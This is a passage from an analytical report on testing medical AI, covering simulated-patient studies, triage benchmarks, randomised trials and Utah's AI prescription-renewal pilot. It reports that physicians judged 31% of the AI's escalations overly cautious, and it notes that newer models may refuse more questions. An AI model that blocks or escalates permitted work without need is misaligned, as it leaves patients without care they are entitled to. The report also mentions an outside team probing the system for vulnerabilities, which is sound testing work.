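Testing how well a product handles a conversation requires someone for it to talk to. Medical schools use the objective structured clinical examination, in which students move between timed stations and meet an actor at each one. The actor follows a script that gives the patient's symptoms and history and specifies what to reveal only if asked. For example, a student who doesn't ask about allergies may not be told that the patient once reacted to penicillin. Every student meets the same patient, and an examiner marks each student against a fixed list.

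Google used an online version of this exam to test AMIE, its research system for medical conversations. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios. Actors held text consultations with AMIE and with a physician in random order, without being told which was which, and specialist physicians rated the results. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and it did better on 30 of the specialists' 32 measures and 25 of the actors' 26.

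Google's researchers then extended the format to scenarios with several visits. In a 2025 study of 100 such scenarios, specialists rated AMIE's management plans as no worse than those of 21 primary care physicians. In another 2025 study, actors could send skin photographs, heart tracings and documents, and AMIE again did better than primary care physicians on most measures.

These are strong results for taking a history from a cooperative patient. But a text consultation leaves out the physical examination, and the doctor can't see that a patient looks grey or has to stop for breath between sentences. Photographs provide only some of this information. Most doctors are also not used to typing to strangers, so the model was compared with weaker performance than they would give in an ordinary appointment. A model can also easily produce long, courteous replies, and raters may give it higher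 scores for them.

A simulated comparison in psychiatry had the opposite result. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, eight experts and 14 medical trainees in the same virtual clinic. On five objective measures of competence, trainees beat Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the specialised medical models, by an average of 27 percentage points, and experts beat it by 37. Raters still gave the best models higher marks than the experts for expressed empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, but they rated the experts higher for interviewing, where the experts asked fewer aimless questions.

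### Ordinary people with invented illnesses

Unlike an actor who has rehearsed a case, a patient at home usually doesn't know which facts are relevant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs with untrained users. Raman and colleagues later reanalysed this experiment to work out where accuracy was lost.

For an Oxford-led study, three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering in each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a level of care and named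 the conditions behind their choice.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and repeated the experiment with a language model playing the participant.

| Who worked through the scenarios | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full text | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Members of the public with the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

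The odds of naming a condition were 1.76 times as high for people in the control group as for people with a chatbot. The two groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care.

For a patient at home, the level of care matters more than the name of the condition. Even with the full text of the scenarios, the models identified the right level of care in only a little over half of them, so better users would not have fixed the problem.

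Much of the drop in accuracy at naming conditions came during the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, well below their scores when working alone. In the 30 transcripts the team read, 16 participants left out important information in their first message, and seven of them added more later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that one user described severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not their location or frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones.

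Some participants missed the right condition even when the model had mentioned it. The model typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of all its suggestions were correct, and participants were poor at choosing between them. The models were also inconsistent. When two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

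Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on those questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the right answer.

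The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now far out of date. The team describes its results as a lower bound on what newer models could achieve, and says it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between how a model performs alone and how it performs with a user. A current model might ask better questions, which would fix much of what went wrong in the transcripts. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with current models to find out. The best-known later test, of ChatGPT Health, had no human users.

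### Triage advice from ChatGPT Health

Within weeks of launching ChatGPT Health in January 2026, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people were using it daily, according to Digital Health Insights. Some of them ask how urgently they need care (triage). For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and entered each one in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played the symptoms down. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours or going to the emergency department now.

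ChatGPT Health recommended waiting for an appointment within 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). Those 64 responses came from only four written cases about two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. Pooling all six illnesses lowers the error rate to about one in six. Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers picked, so neither is an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in ordinary use.

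The comparisons between versions are more informative. In borderline cases, reassurance from family or friends raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, although nearly all of them stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable. A more disturbing result came from a comparison that no hospital could run on real people, involving a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none when it also included normal test results. The test results did not change the danger to him, so something in the product was responding to the wrong information.

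OpenAI welcomed the research but said ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations over several messages, in which users add context. According to Pulse Today, the company also said the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect results to be worse with real users, because people tend to under-report symptoms and misapply good advice. Some patients could do better than the study found, and others worse.

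Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much question format affected the results. They gave the 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. They used either the original wording or a patient-style rewrite with the same facts. The models either chose one of the four options by letter or answered freely, in which case two AI graders converted the reply to a letter.

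| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between formats, but the rate of missed emergencies was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. In patient-style free text, the typical advice for the ketoacidosis case without lab results was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. Graders had to score the main recommendation, so they scored most of these replies as "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed two of the disputed emergency answers considered both safe and appropriate. About 60% of all free-text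 replies made urgent care depend on information the model did not yet have, and 37% asked the patient a question.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with its own asthma case, had the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but never when it had to choose a lettered option. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the model generated a new answer for each format, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it.

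This makes the 52% figure seem a weak measure of danger, but it doesn't show that the chatbots are safe. Advice to check your ketones and then decide works only if the patient has a meter, uses it and understands the result, and many of Bean's participants failed at simpler steps. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers before anyone scores its advice.

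In other tests on written questions, models also continue to underestimate urgency. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. The best reached 78% accuracy, and newer models showed no overall improvement. More recently, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 matched the correct triage level most closely, but all three models rated some cases as less urgent than they were, especially acute and high-risk ones.

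### What simulation can and cannot find

Simulation is useful for studying failures that are rare or that testers can provoke. A clinic might wait years for an aortic dissection to appear in its chat logs, while a tester can write 50 versions of the case in an afternoon. Testers can also invent a patient who swears at the chatbot, contradicts himself, demands opioids or says his wife thinks it's only heartburn. Changing one detail at a time shows which detail caused the failure, as it did with the crisis banner. The developer can then fix the fault and rerun the same cases.

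When evaluators choose the cases, the mix no longer resembles real demand. Suppose a chest-pain tool catches 90% of emergencies and wrongly sends 10% of everyone else to hospital. In a simulated set of 500 emergencies and 500 other cases, 90% of the people it sends need to go. In a population where 50 of 1,000 callers have an emergency, it sends 45 of them along with 95 others, so only about a third need to go. A hospital that planned its staffing from the simulated figure would badly underestimate how many people arrive unnecessarily.

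Simulated use also leaves out most of the workplace. Testing the insulin tool with nurses in a quiet room won't show what they approve at the end of a double shift, or whether the alert reaches anyone on a Sunday. Invented patients don't get worse overnight or fail to find a lift to hospital, so a simulation can't measure deaths or wasted beds. Bean's participants earned £2.25 each and had no pain or fear. Fear might make a real patient describe symptoms more carefully, or leave out the most frightening one.

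Trust takes longer to develop than most experiments last. Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term "temporal collapse" for the mistake of treating performance in one session as evidence of a lasting benefit. Someone who has had 20 good answers about colds and rashes may accept the next one, about chest pain, without questioning it. Another user who has seen one silly mistake may ignore good advice to call an ambulance. A study that gives each person two invented illnesses can't detect either effect.

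#### Checking a software patient

Software that plays the patient is cheap enough to run for thousands of conversations, and researchers already use it. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) used simulated triage conversations partly because real ones were hard to obtain. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) used GPT-5.2 as the triage tool, the simulated patient and the automated judge for one of the systems it tested, although people also rated 40 of the cases. Using one model in every role is risky because the simulated patient may phrase symptoms in the way the tool handles best, and the judge may favor the kind of answer the tool gives.

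Bean and colleagues offer a rare direct comparison of simulated patients with people. The simulated patients did better than human participants at both naming conditions and choosing the level of care, but their results were far too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong, whereas human participants varied. Scenarios that were harder for simulated patients were only slightly harder for people. With GPT-4o, humans scored about three points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher, and this estimate was imprecise. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores had no relationship to the human scores.

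That is strong evidence against using this simulator to approve a product. It doesn't rule out a better simulator, since the team prompted a model to act as a patient instead of building the simulator from real conversations. Mondal and Bhardwaj still want simulators that reflect particular users and settings, which seems reasonable if someone validates them first.

Validating the simulator for the chest-pain tool could start with a few hundred conversations between the tool and recruited users or consenting patients. The testers would measure how often people mention the key symptom in their first message, how they answer follow-up questions, when they give up and what they decide to do. They would tune the simulator on some of the conversations and test it on the rest. Besides sounding like a patient, the simulator would have to reproduce the spread of human behaviour and predict which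 scenarios, and which versions of the tool, lead people to the wrong decision.

Clinicians should also read the simulated messages. A language model rewrote the 60 triage cases in patients' language, with instructions to keep every fact. A physician working with Fraile Navarro rejected eight of the rewrites because they changed the urgency or content. One had moved the illness from the narrator to a relative, and four had softened signs of danger. Scripted answers avoid some of these errors, but they don't cover questions from the tool that the scriptwriter didn't foresee.

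Users respond differently to a new version, so even a simulator that passes would need checking against a new sample of people after each major update. OpenAI could draw that sample from existing conversations with ChatGPT Health, if the users consent, while outside researchers have to recruit people and assign them fictional illnesses.

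## When is a prospective trial needed?

Tests on old records can show that a model gives good answers. In a Harvard study, a model was given emergency-department records as they appeared in the hospital's system. At the early decision points, it matched or beat attending physicians' diagnostic accuracy, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026). But because those patients had already received their care, the study couldn't show whether doctors who saw the model's answers would have acted differently, or whether patients would have been better off.

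A prospective trial can measure what happens to people when a product changes decisions. Suppose a tool correctly flags 100 diagnoses, but clinicians had already thought of 60 of them. They ignore the tool on another 15, and another 10 patients can't get the treatment. Only the remaining 15 patients could benefit from the tool.

### From hidden outputs to randomised care

Shadow deployment shows only what the product would have decided on today's cases as they arrived. In the earlier prescription renewals example, the model would decide on every request while a doctor decided as usual without seeing its answer. After a month, the clinics would compare the two sets of decisions. They might learn that the model often has to decide before the latest kidney test reaches the record, which would not show up in a tidy set of past cases, but they would not learn how doctors or patients respond to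 the model's decisions.

A chatbot is harder to test in shadow mode because someone has to talk to it. Google's AMIE, which had done well with actors, went through a partial shadow trial. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat live. The patient and the doctor saw AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, but its management plan went into a research log that neither could see.

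In clinician adjudication, experts then judge whether the product's advice is acceptable in a real case. Three physicians rated each of AMIE's plans and diagnosis lists alongside those of the doctor who saw the patient, without being told which was which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases analysed.

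These comparisons are not fully independent. The doctors received AMIE's transcript and diagnosis list before the visit, so some may have borrowed from them. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement, often that of the same doctor. On the other hand, the doctors, unlike AMIE, could examine the patient.

The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat on the preset safety grounds. They corrected or added to as many as six chats, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), and doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. But clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints, pregnant patients and anyone who had only a phone to chat on, so it provides little evidence of how AMIE would handle the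 chest-pain role. Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal publication for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The study can only suggest such an improvement because it had no comparison group.

A randomised trial uses chance to decide who gets the product. On average, the groups then differ only in that respect, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the product. Clinicians can apply what they learn from the product to patients in the control group, so some trials randomise clinicians instead of patients.

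### What the trials have found

The most thorough test so far took place at Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer can ignore.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed the care found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the AI tool than among those without it. This is evidence only about clinician error, and it calls for some caution because a reviewer can mistake a fuller note for a better decision.

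In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics were randomly assigned the tool. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

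The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups had a different mix of clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the tool group and 24 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. Both results are null, but the team planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Experts who reviewed the written records of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Yet the trial found no difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs or managed high blood pressure. One possible reason is that officers seldom followed the tool's advice fully. The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers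 fully followed the advice in only 195 of these cases and ignored it in 232. In 716 cases, the experts thought the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot called PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or to go straight to the specialist. It is the largest of the 2026 trials of patient-facing chatbots whose results appear in this report. PreA took a history and wrote a referral report. Consultations fell from 4.41 minutes to 3.14, and specialists' rating of how well the report helped coordinate care rose from 1.73 to 3.69 out of 5.

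The rating is weaker evidence than the time saved, because the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex, and almost any fuller report would have rated higher. Patients also spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so only the doctors saved time. The team found no detectable difference in the specialists' clinical notes and takes this as reassurance that the specialists weren't copying the chatbot, but it also means the trial gives no sign that they made better decisions.

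In mental health, the conversation is the treatment, so no clinician has to act on the output. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) reports that symptoms fell more in people using Therabot than in people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparator because people on it get no attention and know they are missing out, so the trial can't separate Therabot's effect from the effect of being offered anything at all.

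In a trial of distressed university students, those given a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety scores after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the investigators still thought such a tool best suited to early intervention or use alongside other care.

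A longer trial, described in Yesil (2026), *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, did not find that a maternal health chatbot reduced anxiety or depression. It enrolled 400 pregnant women and new parents from American ethnic minorities. Half got the chatbot, and the others got a children's book every month. At 12 months the groups differed by 0.10 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 0.23 points on a 27-point depression scale, differences that chance could easily explain. The groups also did not differ in emergency visits or postpartum check-ups. The chatbot appears to be Rosie, which the University of Maryland designed to give health information, according to Find Trial's *A chatbot providing health information for mothers*. The result doesn't contradict the Therabot trial, because participants did not have to be anxious or depressed to join, so many had little room to improve.

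The table separates what the studies found at each level.

| Product | Process | Clinicians' decisions | Patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Kenya | Better notes | Fewer rated errors; no change in key prescribing | No clear difference in treatment failure |
| PreA, China | Shorter consultations, higher ratings | No detectable change | No health endpoint reported |
| AMIE, Boston | Most doctors who read the transcript found it helpful | Plans about as safe as doctors' | No comparison group |
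| Therabot | High engagement | Does not apply | Fewer symptoms than on a waiting list |
| Student platform | Engagement linked to users' bond with the AI | Does not apply | Less anxiety than with group therapy |
| Maternal chatbot | No difference in check-ups | Does not apply | No difference in anxiety or depression |

None of these trials has yet shown a clear gain in patients' health from a product that works through a clinician. This is some reason to doubt that faster consultations or better notes indicate healthier patients, though the Kenyan trial was too imprecise to rule out a connection.

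### Compared with whom, and by how much?

A trial's result depends heavily on its comparator. The FDA suggests an expert panel or the median clinician but leaves open whether that clinician should be a specialist or a generalist, Digital Health Insights reports. An expert panel suits questions with no single right answer, but few patients could consult a panel instead of using the product. Half of clinicians are better than the median, so their patients could get worse care if a product that only matched the median replaced them.

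Current care is usually the best comparator for a decision about adoption, since it's what patients would otherwise get. For someone with chest pain at two in the morning, that may be a nurse on the phone or a search engine. But current care varies, so the result depends on where the trial is run. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback, which Agweyu and colleagues think may have left the tool less to improve. A clinic without audits and feedback might benefit more.

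The trial should also test whoever will make the decision. If a clinician will use the model, the trial should compare clinicians with and without it, rather than score the model by itself. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) describes a randomised study of this kind, in which 92 physicians worked through five hypothetical cases and performed better with AI. Randomisation made the comparison fair, but the study did not measure effects on real patients. If the model will act alone, the trial should compare it with current care without supervision, because a supervisor who corrects its errors will make it look better than it is.

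Most of these trials were superiority trials, which test whether the product is better. If a tool saves doctors' time or reaches people who have no doctor, a clinic may only need evidence that patients do no worse. A non-inferiority trial tests this using a margin set in advance, which is the largest loss that people would accept in return for the other advantages. The product passes if even the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range stays inside the margin.

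In the Kenyan study, the estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The tool would have passed if the team had set a margin of three extra failures per 1,000 beforehand. But they set no margin, and passing one chosen after the results were known would prove little. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a difference as proof of equal safety, particularly for rare harms.

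Poor trial conduct also has different effects in superiority and non-inferiority trials. For a while, a configuration error gave some of Penda's control clinicians access to the tool, and clinicians at the same clinic could swap advice. Both problems make the groups more alike. This can hide a real benefit in a superiority trial, so the product's maker has a strong reason to prevent it. In a non-inferiority trial, it can hide real harm and help a bad product pass. A regulator that accepts non-inferiority would need to check closely that people assigned the product used it.

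### The model may be gone before the results arrive

A trial tests one version of a model in one role. The maternal chatbot trial enrolled its first participants in October 2023 and published its results in 2026. Penda's trial finished recruiting in July 2025 and reported in June 2026, by which time its model, GPT-4o, was well behind the best models. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". In the Boston study, the team switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because the system had become slow. They expected little loss of performance.

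A trial's result may not hold for later versions of the model. A poor result may lead people to reject AI for a role that a newer model could fill well, and a good result may lead them to trust an update that has lost an important ability. Freezing the tested version avoids the second problem, but it leaves patients with an outdated model, which its developer may withdraw anyway. Innolitics, a consultancy, calls a premarket study a "snapshot" and says its cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. It would shift much of the burden to monitoring after release.

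A group of clinics could keep a trial running as the model is updated, randomising clinicians, adding each new version as another arm and dropping versions that do badly. This adaptive design spares researchers from building a new trial for every update. Each version still needs enough patients, however, and if the model changes every three months, the trial may never record enough serious events to assess any one version. Using the previous version as the control also allows quality to decline gradually. If the trial accepts one extra failure per 1,000 patients with each update, five updates could each pass and together add five failures per 1,000. The clinics would need to keep some patients on the original comparator, or at least compare new versions with its earlier results.

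Another reply is to test a class of versions. The team would define the class in advance, for example as any model from one family that has the same instructions and interface and passes a fixed set of benchmarks, and would apply the result to the whole class. The AMIE study in effect did this without planning to. The approach assumes that versions within the class affect patients in much the same way, and 50 conversations with each of two models are far too few to check that. A class defined as "this model or anything newer" would not work, because a newer model might be more accurate and also refuse more questions.

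Bridging studies seem the most practical of the three for a tool that reads notes. The maker runs the old and new versions on the same cases from the original trial, has clinicians judge the cases where they differ, and then checks in a small live study that users respond to the new version as they did to the old one. Penda's researchers plan to deposit the de-identified notes, the model's outputs, and experts' scores for 2,000 visits, so anyone with a new version could run it on those notes. The FDA's paper discusses a similar but more limited check, in which a maker would repeat the original benchmarks after a change. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering a range of controls on changes, from the maker's own records to authorisation in advance.

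A bridging study can only extend what the original trial established to a new model. AI Consult showed no clear reduction in treatment failure, so a bridging study could not establish one for its successor, however much better the new model scored. Bridging is also harder for a chatbot, because a new version asks different questions and the old transcripts don't contain the patient's answers to them.

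The objection shows that a trial cannot permanently certify a model, but it is a weaker argument against running trials, because much of what they reveal concerns people. Clinical officers ignored nearly a quarter of the red alerts, and most of those alerts were sound. Even with a better model, the same busy clinicians would have to act on the alerts. An update immediately makes the model's measured error rate out of date, but the trial's findings about how staff handle alerts and how often treatment fails without the tool probably still apply.

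### The case against demanding one

The strongest practical argument against a general requirement for prospective trials is that, in most roles, a trial of reasonable size can't produce a clear answer. The Kenyan trial's researchers looked into extending it to detect modest differences in hospitalisation or death and found that they would need more than 100,000 patients, so they stopped. Epocrates suggests that future trials may have to use composite or process endpoints. It quotes Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, as saying that the tool "clearly improves aspects of clinical decision-making" but that turning this into measurable benefit for patients was much harder.

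Waiting for a trial can also harm patients. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect in a baby, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A trial that measures treatment failure at 14 days might not detect such a case. After the first Penda study, Korom told TIME that Penda probably wouldn't want its clinicians to be completely without the tool. If clinicians already believe that a tool prevents errors, it's hard to ask half of them to work without it.

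These are good arguments against requiring a trial for every tool, but they're less persuasive where a mistake could kill. We can't tell from one rescued baby how many patients the tool misled, and clinicians believed in the tool before it was tested in a trial, which found no clear benefit. The Kenyan trial had to be large partly because few people in ordinary primary care come to serious harm within two weeks. A trial limited to people with chest pain would have far more serious events per patient.

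### A rule for requiring a trial

It seems reasonable to require a randomised trial before routine use when a wrong output could cause severe harm, the harm would be hard to reverse by the time anyone noticed, and no one can reliably check the output before it takes effect. Autonomy matters mainly because it can remove the chance to check, but a product that only gives advice can have the same problem. For example, a patient can't check what a chest-pain chatbot tells them. The more independently a product acts, the more its maker should have to prove that someone would catch its errors in time.

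If one of these conditions is missing, a cheaper study can often replace the trial. Where a person checks the output, the maker should show that the check works in practice, since Penda's officers could weigh the advice and often chose badly. Where mistakes are mild or easy to undo, shadow deployment followed by supervised use may be enough. Products such as the autonomous eye test should also be an exception, because a prospective study of accuracy can rely on earlier trials of the treatment.

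Under this rule, the visit notes don't need a randomised trial. The doctor was in the room and can compare the draft with what the patient said, so the clinics should measure how many planted omissions doctors catch before they sign.

Chest-pain advice needs a prospective trial. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji calls performance in real-world triage the "litmus test" for patient-facing diagnostic tools. The trial could randomly assign people who call a nurse line about chest pain to either the tool or a nurse. It could require the tool to miss no more emergencies than the nurses, within a small margin, and to send fewer people to hospital unnecessarily. In the early stages, a nurse would call back everyone the tool told to stay at home.

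The need for a trial is less clear for the insulin role, because a clinician approves each change. But a bad dose can cause a severe low within hours, and a nurse who clears 80 changes in ten minutes isn't really checking them. A trial would also be relatively easy. It could be small, because blood glucose responds within weeks and every patient supplies many readings, and the Stanford study in UpDoc's history shows that researchers can run one. The clinics should compare clinicians who use the model with current care, and count severe lows as well as average glucose.

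Whether prescription renewals need a prospective trial depends on the drug. For antihistamines, a period in shadow mode and regular audits would be enough. The model should not renew blood thinners until a trial supports it, because the harm could occur before anyone reviews the prescription again. This rule is much stricter than current regulation, since very few authorised AI devices are linked to a registered prospective trial. Most of those devices still wouldn't need one under this rule, provided a specialist actually looks at the same scan.

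## How many supervised cases justify less supervision?

A company can put an AI into a risky role without a trial if people supervise it closely at first. In a staged release, a clinician first approves everything the AI does, then reviews its decisions after they take effect, and finally reviews only a sample. Patients get the service while evidence builds up, and early mistakes do less harm because someone can catch them. But somebody has to decide how many good decisions the AI must make before the clinician stops approving each one. Utah has written such numbers into agreements with several companies, mostly for prescription renewals.

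### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a limited time to test an AI product. In October 2025 it agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, and the service started in January 2026. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It then approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

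The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
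3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks.

Published accounts of these phases differ. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes review for the first 250 patients, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes it for the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The state changed the rule, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says a group of medications now moves to phase two once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases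 in phase two. But the signed agreement requires a review of every case, and the state's list of changes doesn't include a switch to sampling.

Doctronic had little evidence about prescription renewals before it started doing them. Its proposal to Utah cited a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Diagnosing urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the state should have demanded data on renewals before launch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

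### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians thought 69% of the AI's escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

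If 1,000 patients had asked for renewals, the AI would have recommended about 720. The first physician would have accepted 655 of those (91%) and questioned 65, and about 22 would have satisfied neither physician. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports how many cases the pilot actually had, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. An agreement rate of 91% has a 95% uncertainty range of roughly 84% to 95% if it comes from 100 cases, and 89% to 93% if from 1,000.

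The 97% figure also comes from a review process that favored agreement. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The second physician might have questioned some of the renewals that the first accepted, if asked to review them. If both physicians had to approve, the rate could not be higher than 91%.

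Still, a disagreement did not necessarily mean a dangerous mistake. Most of the second physicians thought the first had asked for information unnecessarily. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated every disagreement as minor-to-moderate risk or lower, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

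### The medical board and the state

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which it had learned about only after launch. In a letter from 11 members, the board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects, started an interacting drug or stopped benefiting from the treatment. Its chair, Alan Smith, pointed out to The Philadelphia Inquirer that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

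The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. That was a good answer to the call for immediate suspension, but it did not address the board's main worry, which was what would happen once physicians stopped approving each refill.

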